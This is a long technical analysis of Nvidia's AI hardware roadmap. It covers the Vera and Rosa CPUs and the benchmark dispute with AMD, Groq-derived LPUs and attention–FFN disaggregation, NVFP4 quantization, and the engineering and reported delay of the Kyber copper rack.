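NVLink-C2C connects Vera to its GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The link is coherent, meaning that the hardware keeps the processors' copies of shared data consistent, so software does not have to copy data back and forth. Vera can have up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than twice the 576 GB of HBM on the two Rubin GPUs it serves. While an agent waits for a tool to run, a 10 GB KV cache could move to Vera's memory and come back in about 11 milliseconds.

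An NVL72 rack has 36 Vera CPUs, with 3,168 cores in total. For agents that need more, Nvidia sells a rack with 256 Vera CPUs and 22,528 cores. Vera is therefore used both to serve the GPUs on its own board and to run large numbers of sandboxes in separate racks. Most of the dispute over its design concerns the second use.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about Rosa

Nearly everything known about Rosa comes from a few lines near the end of a July 2026 blog post about Vera. Nvidia wrote that Rosa will use a new core, Rigel, which follows version 9.2 of Arm's instruction set. Rigel is meant to deliver more performance per core than Olympus "while keeping the same silicon footprint". Nvidia says Rigel will have better instruction delivery, a larger L2 cache and more efficient memory handling.

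Instruction delivery covers predicting which instructions a core will need, then fetching and decoding them. The L2 cache is a small memory that belongs to a single core. In Olympus it holds 2 megabytes, and the core can read from it in about ten cycles, much faster than from main memory. Nvidia did not explain what it meant by memory handling, but it could include prefetching, in which the core loads data before the program needs it. All three reduce the time a core spends waiting, which helps with the irregular code that agents run.

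The instruction set will probably matter least. Olympus already follows version 9.2, so software written for Vera should run on Rosa without much trouble.

Nvidia has not quantified the performance gain or disclosed Rosa's core count, cache sizes, clock speed, power draw or memory bandwidth. It has also not disclosed the speed of the link to the GPUs or how many GPUs each Rosa will serve.

Based on the unchanged footprint, a rough guess is that Rosa will have about as many cores as Vera, if Nvidia keeps them all on one die of about the same size. A much higher number would require a larger die or several dies. Nvidia criticised competitors in its July post for using several dies, but it hasn't said that Rosa will have only one.

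A newer manufacturing process would make it easier to fit a larger cache and a faster core into the same area. *NVIDIA Rosa CPUs Reportedly Utilize TSMC's 2nm or A16* (Mujtaba, 2026) relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that Nvidia is considering TSMC's 2-nanometre process or A16, which analysts also expect Feynman to use. The quoted passage describes speculation by industry insiders and mentions Rosa as a source of demand for polishing materials. The article dates Rosa to 2029 in its text but 2028 in a table. Nvidia's roadmap lists 2028.

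### Fast cores or many cores

In its July post, Nvidia described Vera as a "max single-threaded CPU at scale", meaning every core stays fast even when all are busy. Rigel continues this approach. AMD argues that buyers should look instead at how much work a rack can do with a fixed power supply.

The two goals conflict because, as with stacked dies, slowing the cores saves enough power to run more of them. Suppose one chip has 88 cores that each finish a task in 1 second, and another uses the same power to run 256 cores that each take 1.5 seconds. The second chip finishes about 171 tasks per second, nearly twice as many as the first. But an agent that must run 40 tasks in sequence waits 60 seconds on the second chip, compared with 40 on the first.

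Phoronix, a site that tests hardware on Linux, published the first outside tests of Vera in May. Cozma and Lam report that Vera was on average 63% faster than Grace, 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P and 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, which reaches 5 gigahertz. The tests were seriously limited because Phoronix had one day with a pre-production machine, and Nvidia chose which programs it could run and did not allow it to measure power or clock speed.

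The 10% lead also doesn't show that each Vera core is faster, because the EPYC 9575F has fewer cores than Vera, at 64. If each machine had one processor and the programs used every core, a Vera core did about 20% less work than an AMD core. Some of the programs probably left cores idle, so Vera's cores probably compare better than that.

Nvidia claims that Vera delivers 1.8 times the performance of x86 per core. Its own results on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of test programs, show a smaller lead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that a machine with two Vera CPUs scored 925, 3% more than the 898 scored by one with two AMD EPYC 9755s. The AMD machine had 256 cores and the Vera machine 176, so Vera did about 1.5 times as much work per core. The larger figures come from selected parts of the suite, such as compiling code.

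The EPYC 9755 is also easy to beat on this measure. ServeTheHome notes that it reaches only 4.1 gigahertz, and that AMD sells some models for high clock speeds and others for maximum throughput. Nvidia did not compare Vera with either kind.

AMD replied to the Phoronix tests in June with *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026), which estimates throughput for racks limited to 100 kilowatts. Compared with a rack of Veras, a rack of AMD's current 192-core EPYC 9965 would do 2.37 times as much work, and a rack of Venice, its next generation with up to 256 cores, would do 3.3 times as much. AMD argues that agents depend on databases, web servers and caches, and that the need for these grows with the number of agents.

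AMD estimated Vera's performance for this comparison rather than measuring it. According to its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), it multiplied its older results for Grace on six workloads by 1.63, the average from Phoronix. AMD also estimated Venice's speed and derived each machine's power from the processors' rated power. The document describes the results as a directional comparison. Tom's Hardware adds that the workloads are general data center tasks and that performance does not rise linearly with the number of machines in a rack.

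Nvidia's SPEC results suggest that AMD underestimated Vera's speed. On the older SPEC CPU 2017, AMD's figures imply that a machine with two EPYC 9965s is 1.9 times as fast as one with two Veras. Nvidia measured Vera as roughly level with the EPYC 9755. For both to be right, the 9965 would have to be nearly twice as fast as the 9755 with only 1.5 times as many cores. Different versions of SPEC could account for some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it.

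AMD's later claim for Venice is also smaller. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* reports that the 256-core chip is more than twice as fast as Vera, while the June estimate implied more than four times as fast. AMD assumed that a rack would hold 29% fewer Venice machines than Vera machines because each Venice machine uses more power. If the chip is just over twice as fast, a Venice rack would have about 1.4 times the throughput of a Vera rack, which is still a clear advantage for AMD but far below the 3.3 times in the June estimate.

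AMD may threaten Nvidia more on speed per core, the measure Nvidia prefers. In June, AMD estimated that a 64-core Venice would be 27% faster per core than Vera and a 96-core version 11% faster. In the later benchmarks, the 96-core chip's lead grew to 20%. Venice also has 16 memory channels with a total bandwidth of about 1.6 terabytes per second, a third more than Vera. Rigel will need a substantial gain over Olympus to match Venice, which AMD already had in 2026.

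Vera has done well in more recent tests. In October, Phoronix compared dual-processor machines on scientific software, and TweakPC's *NVIDIA: Vera-Plattform setzt Server-Systeme von AMD und Intel erheblich unter Druck* (2026) reports that Vera was strongest where programs needed a lot of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* found that Vera led in Python, which agents use heavily, but noted that no standard test yet covers an agent's whole loop. Tuning programs to Olympus may improve performance further. Shilov's *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim of gains of up to 39%.

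The better design depends on the workload. A CPU that serves expensive GPUs should have fast cores, since its delays can leave the GPUs idle, while a rack that runs databases or thousands of sandboxes that aren't time-sensitive can use slower cores if there are enough of them. Nvidia accepts this trade-off. Ian Buck, who runs its data center business, told Tom's Hardware that Vera's design "will come at the cost of the legacy workload", meaning the ordinary cloud software that many-core chips handle well.

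### A new CPU every two years

Rosa is due two years after Vera. Tom's Hardware describes this as a cut in Nvidia's CPU development cycle from four years to two, and suggests that the company added a second design team. Designing a processor takes several years, so releasing one every two years requires starting the next before the last is finished. AMD and Intel already work at about this pace.

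The change is smaller when measured by shipping dates. Grace has been shipping since 2023, according to Mujtaba's table, and Vera followed three years later, in 2026.

The faster cycle also lets Nvidia pair each new GPU architecture with its own CPU. Grace served both Hopper and Blackwell, as ITdaily's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin (again)* (2026) notes. Vera will serve Rubin and Rubin Ultra, which share an architecture, and Rosa will arrive with Feynman. Nvidia can change the CPU, the GPU and the link between them together. But a delay to either chip could hold up the whole platform, unless Nvidia designs Feynman to work with Vera too.

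Nvidia can control this schedule more easily now that it designs its own cores, because it no longer has to wait for Arm to finish one. Rigel also looks like a revision of Olympus, judging by the improvements Nvidia lists, and a revision should take less time than a new design. But Nvidia has not yet delivered two server CPUs two years apart.

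## Groq LPUs, NVFP4 and NVLink

A faster CPU shortens the time an AI agent waits for its tools. To shorten the time it waits for the model to generate text, Nvidia plans to use LPUs, the inference processors it licensed from the start-up Groq. The first, the LP30, is already in production. The LP35, due in 2027, adds the 4-bit number format NVFP4, and the LP40, due in 2028, adds NVLink.

### Why memory limits decode

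During decode, the processor has to read weights and the user's KV cache from memory again for every token. This sets a ceiling on the speed for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 31 GB. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so a single GPU can't generate more than about 620 tokens per second for one user, and this limit falls as the KV cache grows.

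Most of the GPU's arithmetic units are idle in the meantime. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Rubin can read 38 trillion 4-bit weights per second, enough for 77 trillion operations per second, which is about 0.2% of its dense rating of 35 petaflops. Operators use the remaining capacity by serving hundreds of users in one batch, so each weight is read only once for all of them. That raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

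### How an LPU works

An LPU keeps the weights in SRAM on the processor die. Nvidia sells LPUs in a 256-LPU rack called the Groq 3 LPX. The per-LPU figures below are Nvidia's rack figures divided by 256.

| | LPX rack | One LPU | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB SRAM | 0.5 GB | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 40 PB/s | 156 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Arithmetic | 315 petaflops FP8 | 1.2 petaflops | 35 petaflops FP4 (dense) |
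| Links to other processors | 640 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second per chip. That adds up to 38.4 petabytes per second for the rack, which Nvidia evidently rounded up to 40.

An LPU can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds. The LPU also has much less computing power. At 8 bits per weight, its SRAM supplies weights fast enough for 0.3 petaflops when it serves one user, so it needs a batch of about four users to use all its computing power. By the same calculation, Rubin needs a batch of about 450.

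The second difference from a GPU is that the timing of every operation on an LPU is predictable. A GPU decides during execution what to fetch and which task to run next, and the time each step takes depends on what is in its caches and what else is using the memory. The LPU has no caches, and its chip is divided into strips that each do one job: store data, multiply matrices, do simpler arithmetic or rearrange values. Data crosses the strips in 320-byte units, moving one step per clock cycle. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains that this lets the compiler, which translates a model into instructions, work out where any piece of data will be ten cycles later by counting ten steps.

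The compiler plans transfers between chips in the same way. It fixes the link each piece of data will take and the clock cycles on which it leaves and arrives. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so Nvidia uses a link protocol that cancels the drift. A fixed schedule also makes power use predictable. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the rack can signal its power regulators for current in advance, which reduces voltage dips by 60%.

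The scheduling matters at least as much as the fast memory. By the formula above, an LPX rack has enough bandwidth to run Gemma 4 at 1.2 million tokens per second. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, measured 3,431 tokens per second in August, with prompts of 100,000 tokens. Even the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have enough combined bandwidth for about 45,000 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth is therefore no longer the main limit on either machine at these speeds.

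Nvidia attributes much of the remaining delay to the start of each transfer, when ordinary hardware has to choose a link, synchronise the two ends and resolve conflicts with other traffic. A model with 60 layers, spread over many chips that combine their results twice per layer, requires 120 exchanges per token. If each exchange took 5 microseconds to start, the startup delays would total 0.6 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 1,700 tokens per second regardless of memory bandwidth. The LPU's compiler handles link choice, synchronisation and traffic conflicts in advance. The LPU can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still computing the rest.

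This speed requires a lot of hardware per user. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia, at Hot Chips, gave a total output of 11,000 tokens per second for one rack running Gemma 4. If that figure came from a similar setup, a rack of 256 processors can serve only about three users at the measured speed.

### The LP30 and the Groq deal

Groq's first LPU, from 2020, had 230 megabytes of SRAM. Patel and colleagues report that the second never became a product because its links failed to reach their planned speed. They also report that Nvidia had no part in designing the third, the LP30.

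Nvidia struck a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq in December 2025. Groq still exists as a separate company, although StorageReview and others call the deal an acquisition. Patel and colleagues argue that a full takeover would probably have failed an antitrust review. The licence also took effect immediately, which let Nvidia present a finished rack design less than four months later. In October 2026, former Groq engineers sued Groq's board, alleging that it gave Nvidia the LPU and the team behind it while keeping billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

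On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the LPX was in full production. The cloud company Nebius will be the first to offer it, and Groq plans to follow in its own inference cloud.

Samsung makes the LP30 on a 4-nanometre process. The chip needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so Nvidia can make LPUs without cutting GPU production. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) reports production of about 10,000 wafers a month and forecasts more than 15,000 in 2027.

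### Dividing a model between GPUs and LPUs

Large models don't fit easily in SRAM. StorageReview calculates that the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, contain 669 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they fill 669 GB, or slightly more than five LPX racks, not counting users' KV caches. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs alone are too expensive for serving tokens at large scale. Nvidia therefore pairs them with GPUs.

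Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part reads the user's KV cache so that a token can draw on the earlier text. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are specialised feed-forward networks. StorageReview found that feed-forward weights make up 95–99% of the size of popular open models.

The KV cache grows with the text and differs for every user, while the feed-forward weights stay the same. That makes attention a good fit for the GPU's large memory and feed-forward work a good fit for the LPU's fixed schedule. Nvidia calls this split attention–FFN disaggregation. After the GPUs have processed the prompt, one layer of decode works like this:

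1. The GPUs compute attention for the new token using the KV cache.
2. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the LPX racks over Ethernet.
3. The LPUs that hold the chosen experts process it.
4. The LPUs send the combined result back, and the GPUs start on the next layer.

Little data crosses between the racks. In DeepSeek R1, the list sent between them has 7,168 numbers. At two bytes each, sending it back and forth for all 61 layers takes about 1.7 megabytes per token. At 400 tokens per second, one user would generate 0.7 gigabytes of traffic per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes a tray with a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, which could carry about 70 times as much.

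The number of crossings is a bigger problem. Sixty-one layers mean 122 crossings per token, one after another. Suppose each takes 5 microseconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per token in total:

| Speed for one user | Time available per token | Share spent on crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens per second | 2.5 ms | 24% |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 1 ms | 61% |
| 2,000 tokens per second | 0.5 ms | more than all of it |

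The 5 microseconds are an assumption, but the crossings matter more as the target speed rises. Some of the delay comes from converting between two kinds of network. The LPUs follow a fixed schedule and the GPUs don't, so Nvidia puts an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, between them. The FPGA also translates Groq's link protocol into Ethernet. The data then passes through an Ethernet switch and the GPU's network card. Nvidia says data crosses once per full-attention layer, so models that use full attention in only some layers should lose less time.

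Nvidia hides part of the delay by dividing users into small groups. While the GPUs compute attention for one group, the LPUs do the feed-forward work for another, and then the groups swap. This keeps the hardware busy, but each user's token still has to make every trip between the GPUs and LPUs.

Nvidia offers two other ways to combine the racks. In one, the GPUs process the prompt and send the whole KV cache to the LPUs once, and the LPUs generate the entire answer. This avoids repeated transfers between the GPUs and LPUs, but both the model and the cache have to fit in the LPX racks.

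The other is speculative decoding. A small draft model on the LPUs guesses the next few tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks them all in one pass, accepting the guesses up to the first mistake. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Only draft tokens and corrections cross between the racks, so Ethernet's delay matters much less. The method works best on predictable text. Nvidia may have used it in its coding test of Gemma 4. The median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, but a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,500, which is more variation than one would expect from fixed timing alone.

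There is still little evidence for how well the combined system performs. Nvidia claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72, its first 72-GPU rack. That comparison is at 400 tokens per second per user, where GPU racks are inefficient. At Hot Chips, Nvidia showed that adding LPUs to Vera Rubin raised the top speed per user up to fivefold, but total throughput fell as more work moved to the LPUs. The Artificial Analysis test does not establish how well the attention split works, because Gemma 4 is small enough to run on a single LPX rack.

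### What happened to Rubin CPX

Before the Groq deal, Nvidia had planned to release a different specialised processor, Rubin CPX, at the end of 2026. It was meant for prefill, which depends less on memory speed, so it could use GDDR7, the cheaper memory in gaming graphics cards. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists 128 GB of GDDR7 and 30 petaflops in NVFP4 (probably a sparse figure), compared with 25 petaflops for a single Rubin die.

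StorageReview describes the LPX as the successor to CPX, which is no longer on the roadmap. But CPX would have accelerated prefill, while the LPX accelerates decode. In the current plan, ordinary Rubin GPUs handle prefill. *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia told ServeTheHome it was concentrating on LPUs to improve decode.

Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that Nvidia's Ian Buck described CPX as postponed and said a similar chip could arrive with Feynman. Zuhair also mentions reports of a redesign that replaces GDDR7 with HBM. Using HBM would remove much of CPX's cost advantage.

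### NVFP4

The LP30 doesn't support number formats smaller than 8 bits. NVFP4, which Nvidia's GPUs have supported since Blackwell, uses little more than 4 bits per value.

NVFP4 stores each value as one of 16 4-bit codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Real weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the format adds two scale factors. Every block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, and a whole tensor, such as a table of weights, shares a 32-bit scale. The processor multiplies the 4-bit value by both scales to recover a weight. The block scale adds 8 bits for every 16 values, or half a bit each, for a total of 4.5 bits per value. The tensor's scale adds almost nothing, because millions of values share it.

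Take a block whose largest value is 0.62, with the tensor scale set to 1. To map 0.62 onto 6, the largest 4-bit value, the block scale should be 0.62 ÷ 6 = 0.1033. The nearest number the 8-bit scale can represent is 0.1016. Four of the block's 16 values then come out like this:

| Original value | Divided by 0.1016 | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6.10 | 6 | 0.609 |
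| −0.25 | −2.46 | −2 | −0.203 |
| 0.11 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.102 |
| 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.051 |

Two of the four are off by about a fifth or more. A model can tolerate these errors because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out.

The small blocks limit the damage from unusually large values, because an outlier in NVFP4 forces a coarse scale on only the 15 other values in its block. MXFP4, an earlier open standard, uses blocks of 32, and its scales must be powers of two. With a scale of 0.125, the usual choice for this block, MXFP4 would round 0.62 to 0.5.

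Large models lose little accuracy when they run inference in NVFP4. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek R1 from 8 bits to NVFP4 in June 2025, the model's score fell from 85% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 81% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 rose from 89% to 91%, probably by chance. In December 2025, researchers at MIT found that NVFP4 still loses accuracy on numbers that scale to between 4 and 6, because it has no values in that range. A number that scales to 5, for example, is off by a fifth. The researchers improved accuracy by scaling some blocks to a maximum of 4 instead of 6.

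Training in NVFP4 is harder because small errors can build up over many updates. In September 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, but did slightly worse on coding. The researchers kept some layers at higher precision and rounded some values up or down at random so that the errors would average out. In a separate test, a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more data to match one trained in NVFP4.

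Nvidia went further in March 2026 with Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model that it pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. This shows the format is usable for training at that scale, though most of the evidence still comes from Nvidia. Only the inference results matter for LPUs, and they are good enough to make 4-bit weights a reasonable default for large models.

### LP35: fewer chips for the same model

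NVFP4 is worth more on an LPU than on a GPU because SRAM is so scarce. Assume that the LP35 keeps the LP30's 0.5 GB per chip. A model with a trillion weights then needs:

| Format | Bits per weight | Total size | LPUs | LPX racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 | 1,000 GB | 2,000 | 7.8 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 562.5 GB | 1,125 | 4.4 |

That comes to five whole racks instead of eight. Both are minimums, since they leave no SRAM for intermediate results. Leaving the attention weights on the GPUs would save only a few percent.

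Some models already come in 4-bit formats, but the LP30 can't take full advantage of them. The feed-forward weights of Kimi K2.5, another Chinese open model, would fit in about four racks at 4 bits, but would need eight if the LP30 has to store them at 8 bits.

Patel and colleagues expect the LP35 to stay on Samsung's 4-nanometre process and change little beyond the new format, because Nvidia wants to bring it out quickly. Its main benefit would be lower cost. The LP30 already has far more memory bandwidth than it can use for one user, so halving the bytes will do more to reduce the number of racks needed than to increase speed.

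### LP40: from Ethernet to NVLink

Nvidia's engineers will have much more influence over the LP40, which Nvidia plans to release with Feynman in 2028. Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to make it on a 3-nanometre process. They also report plans to bond DRAM directly to the chip. This DRAM would be slightly slower than SRAM but hold more, so a large model might need far fewer LPUs than estimated above. The manufacturer may still change. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reported in June that Samsung was negotiating for the order.

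The LP40's main new feature on Nvidia's roadmap is NVLink. ServeTheHome points out that NVLink could connect LPUs directly to GPUs, or it might only replace Groq's links between LPUs. Tom's Hardware and The Next Platform both expect it to connect LPUs to the rest of the system.

Data crossing between a GPU and an LPU today passes through an FPGA, an Ethernet switch and a network card. Over a direct NVLink connection, a GPU could write its result straight into an LPU's memory through a single type of switch. If that cut a crossing from 5 microseconds to 1, the 122 crossings in DeepSeek R1 would take 0.12 milliseconds instead of 0.6. At 1,000 tokens per second, they would take up 12% of the time available for each token instead of 61%.

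NVLink also gives a Rubin GPU nearly seven times the bandwidth of the scale-out network. One user's traffic would use only a tiny fraction of either's bandwidth, but the extra capacity would help when many users share the system. The Next Platform expects the LP40 to share coherent memory with Rosa and Feynman, so software would not have to pack data into messages.

Using NVLink between the LPUs themselves looks less attractive. NVLink switches handle traffic as it arrives, while an LPU needs every transfer to arrive at a time known in advance. Nvidia has argued that networks which resolve conflicts at run time are poorly suited to very fast decode. Yet Patel and colleagues expect the LP40 to support NVLink in place of Groq's protocol. Nvidia would then have to make NVLink's timing predictable, perhaps by connecting LPUs directly without switches, or lose some of the LPU's main advantage.

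Copper NVLink cables reach only a metre or two, so the LPUs would have to sit in the same rack as the GPUs or right beside it, unless Nvidia connects them with optical links.

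## Copper racks: Oberon, Kyber and the midplane problem

Nvidia connects GPUs with copper wherever the distance allows. A passive copper cable is cheap, draws no power and has no parts that wear out, while an optical link needs a laser and converter circuits, which use power and sometimes fail. Huang said in 2024 that optical links would have added 20 kilowatts to the Blackwell NVL72, Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack. According to TechPowerUp, that rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so optical links would have raised its power use by about a sixth.

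### Why faster signals don't travel as far

Copper wires lose more of a signal as its frequency rises. High-frequency current concentrates near the surface of the wire. At 56 gigahertz it flows in roughly the outer 0.3 micrometres, so most of the metal carries almost no current. The insulation around the wire also absorbs a little energy in every cycle.

Each time a copper link doubles its data rate by doubling its frequency, its reach shortens by 30% to 50%, and a rack is already about two metres tall. If the insulation causes most of the loss, a cable that used to deliver a thousandth of the signal's power delivers only a millionth at the doubled frequency, and has to be half as long to deliver a thousandth again. If surface crowding causes most of the loss, the reach shrinks by only about 30%.

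### Oberon: 72 GPUs joined by cables

Oberon's trays are stacked flat, with the switch trays in the middle so that no cable runs the full height of the rack. In the Blackwell version, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so data can get from any GPU to any other through a single switch chip. Each connection uses four pairs of wires, with one cable per pair, so the rack's 72 GPUs need 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 cables.

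Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the second generation of this rack. Nvidia removed the cables inside the compute trays but kept the ones at the back.

Cables become a problem at 144 GPUs. The Miami Herald (2026) relays SemiAnalysis's estimate that a cabled Rubin Ultra NVL144 might need more than 20,000 cables and weigh over 30% more. Doubling the number of GPUs would by itself bring the count to only about 10,000, so SemiAnalysis seems to assume about twice as many cables per GPU, which would make sense for a package with four dies instead of two.

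### Kyber: 144 GPUs on a circuit board

In a Kyber rack, the compute trays, which Nvidia calls blades, stand upright, side by side. They plug into the front of a large circuit board called the midplane, and the switch trays plug into the back. Copper traces inside the board replace the cables.

Nvidia first showed Kyber in March 2025 and had changed it considerably by March 2026:

| | 2025 prototype | 2026 version |
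|---|---|---|
| Chassis per rack | 4 | 2 |
| Blades per chassis | 18 | 18 |
| GPU packages per blade | 2 (implied by the total) | 4 |
| GPU packages per rack | 144 | 144 |
| Rack power | 600 kW | not restated |

The new version has half as many blades, each with twice as many GPUs and two Vera CPUs. Wccftech noticed that the GPUs in the March 2026 rack looked squarer than the long package Nvidia had originally drawn, which hints that they already had two dies instead of four. If so, the rack might need closer to 300 kilowatts than 600.

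### Power and cooling

Electrical power is voltage times current. Oberon distributes power inside the rack at about 54 volts. A 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000 amperes at that voltage, but only 750 at 800 volts. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same copper would lose about 220 times less power as heat at 800 volts.

Nvidia therefore plans to feed Kyber with 800-volt direct current. A power rack next to it converts the building's alternating current, which frees space in the Kyber rack for computing. One power rack on display in March 2026 had seven 110-kilowatt units, enough to supply 660 kilowatts with one in reserve. It also had batteries to absorb the swings in demand when all the GPUs in a training run start and stop work together.

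StorageReview repeats Nvidia's claim that 800 volts carries over 150% more power through the same copper and avoids the 200-kilogram copper bars that would otherwise feed a single rack. The 150% gain is presumably relative to the alternating current that data centers use today, because the gain over 54 volts would be nearly fifteenfold.

Nvidia has shown 800-volt power working in its own laboratory, as Roach (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*. Large deliveries of 800-volt equipment may not come until 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast relayed by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. That report is third-hand, but it is consistent with the reported delay of the rack itself.

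The 2025 prototype used liquid to cool everything in its blades, including the storage drives. About 14 litres of water must flow through the rack every second to remove 600 kilowatts if the water warms by 10 °C. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow at 50 cubic metres per second.

### Why the midplane is hard to make

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe the midplane as a 78-layer board of nearly one square metre. The manufacturer makes it by pressing together three 26-layer sections. The gaps between traces are 25 micrometres or less, about a third of the width of a human hair. Each trace's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in the signal, must stay within 5% of the target because part of the signal bounces back wherever the impedance changes.

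Each connection has to carry about 448 gigabits per second over board traces that lose several times as much signal per centimetre as a good cable. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* lists the materials meant to limit the loss: a top-grade copper laminate, quartz cloth and PTFE (the polymer in non-stick pans). PTFE is soft and bonds poorly, so it is difficult to drill and press into a precise stack.

A board with this many layers is also hard to make without defects. If each layer had a 99% chance of being good, only 46% of 78-layer boards would have no bad layer. Testing the three sections before pressing them together helps, since 77% of sections would be good, but a mistake in the final pressing still ruins all three. One bad trace can make a whole midplane useless, while a technician can repair an Oberon rack by replacing the bad cable.

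### The July 2026 report

On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis claimed in a series of posts on X that Kyber NVL144 had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). Nvidia had planned Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. A delay that long would bring Kyber out at about the same time as Feynman, so Rubin Ultra might hardly use the rack Nvidia designed for it.

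SemiAnalysis also wrote that Nvidia had cancelled its stopgap, the NVL72x2, which would have joined two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper NVLink to form a 144-GPU domain without a midplane. Cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". The posts don't elaborate, but technicians normally reach a rack's cables and cooling pipes from behind, where the second rack would have stood, and operators would have had to install, repair and shut down the two racks as one machine.

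Nvidia had reportedly dropped a two-rack design before, the Blackwell NVL36x2. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo attributed the decision to limited resources and customers' preferences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels development of dual-rack 72 GPU GB200*. That version had been expected to be the most popular, according to earlier reports.

The posts also said that the eight-rack NVL576, which needs optical links, would probably be late too or ship only in small numbers. That left Nvidia with "no proven solution" for a Rubin Ultra domain of more than 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to compensate by selling many more Oberon racks, with both Rubin and Rubin Ultra.

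Shares in circuit-board suppliers fell the next day. Quartz reports losses of 18% at Kingboard Laminates, 11% at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, 10% at Elite Material and up to 10% at Ibiden, while Nvidia's shares barely moved. The falls don't confirm the delay, because the sellers were reacting to the same posts. Before the fall, Kingboard had gained over 470% since the start of the year. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, analysts saw mostly profit-taking.

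### Nvidia's reply and the evidence since

Nvidia first called its roadmap "intact" on 6 July, in a reply to Tom's Hardware. It didn't respond to follow-up questions, and Tom's Hardware noted that the statement could refer to a roadmap Nvidia had already revised. Even the March roadmap is consistent with both accounts, because it offers Rubin Ultra in both Oberon and Kyber racks. Nvidia could ship only the Oberon version in 2027 and still say Rubin Ultra had arrived on time.

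The trade newspaper DigiTimes took the reply as a firmer denial. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, writes that Nvidia denied reports of a delay to 2028. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, cites Taiwanese supply-chain sources who thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans. The rack could still be late even if those plans hold. A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but, as Shilov noted, did not address the Kyber rumours.

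Nothing published since then settles the matter. In August, MPAK (2026), in *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти*, put the price of a Kyber NVL144 at $41.6 million, or about $290,000 per GPU. This suggests that people still expected the product, but doesn't show when it will ship. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, reports that in October Nvidia gave its Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. That should help more companies build the current racks, whatever happens to Kyber.

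Huang resigned in November. In Nvidia's results that month, interim chief executive Colette Kress said "our roadmap is on track". *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes that roadmap as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Those dates are for GPUs, and Rubin Ultra can ship without Kyber.

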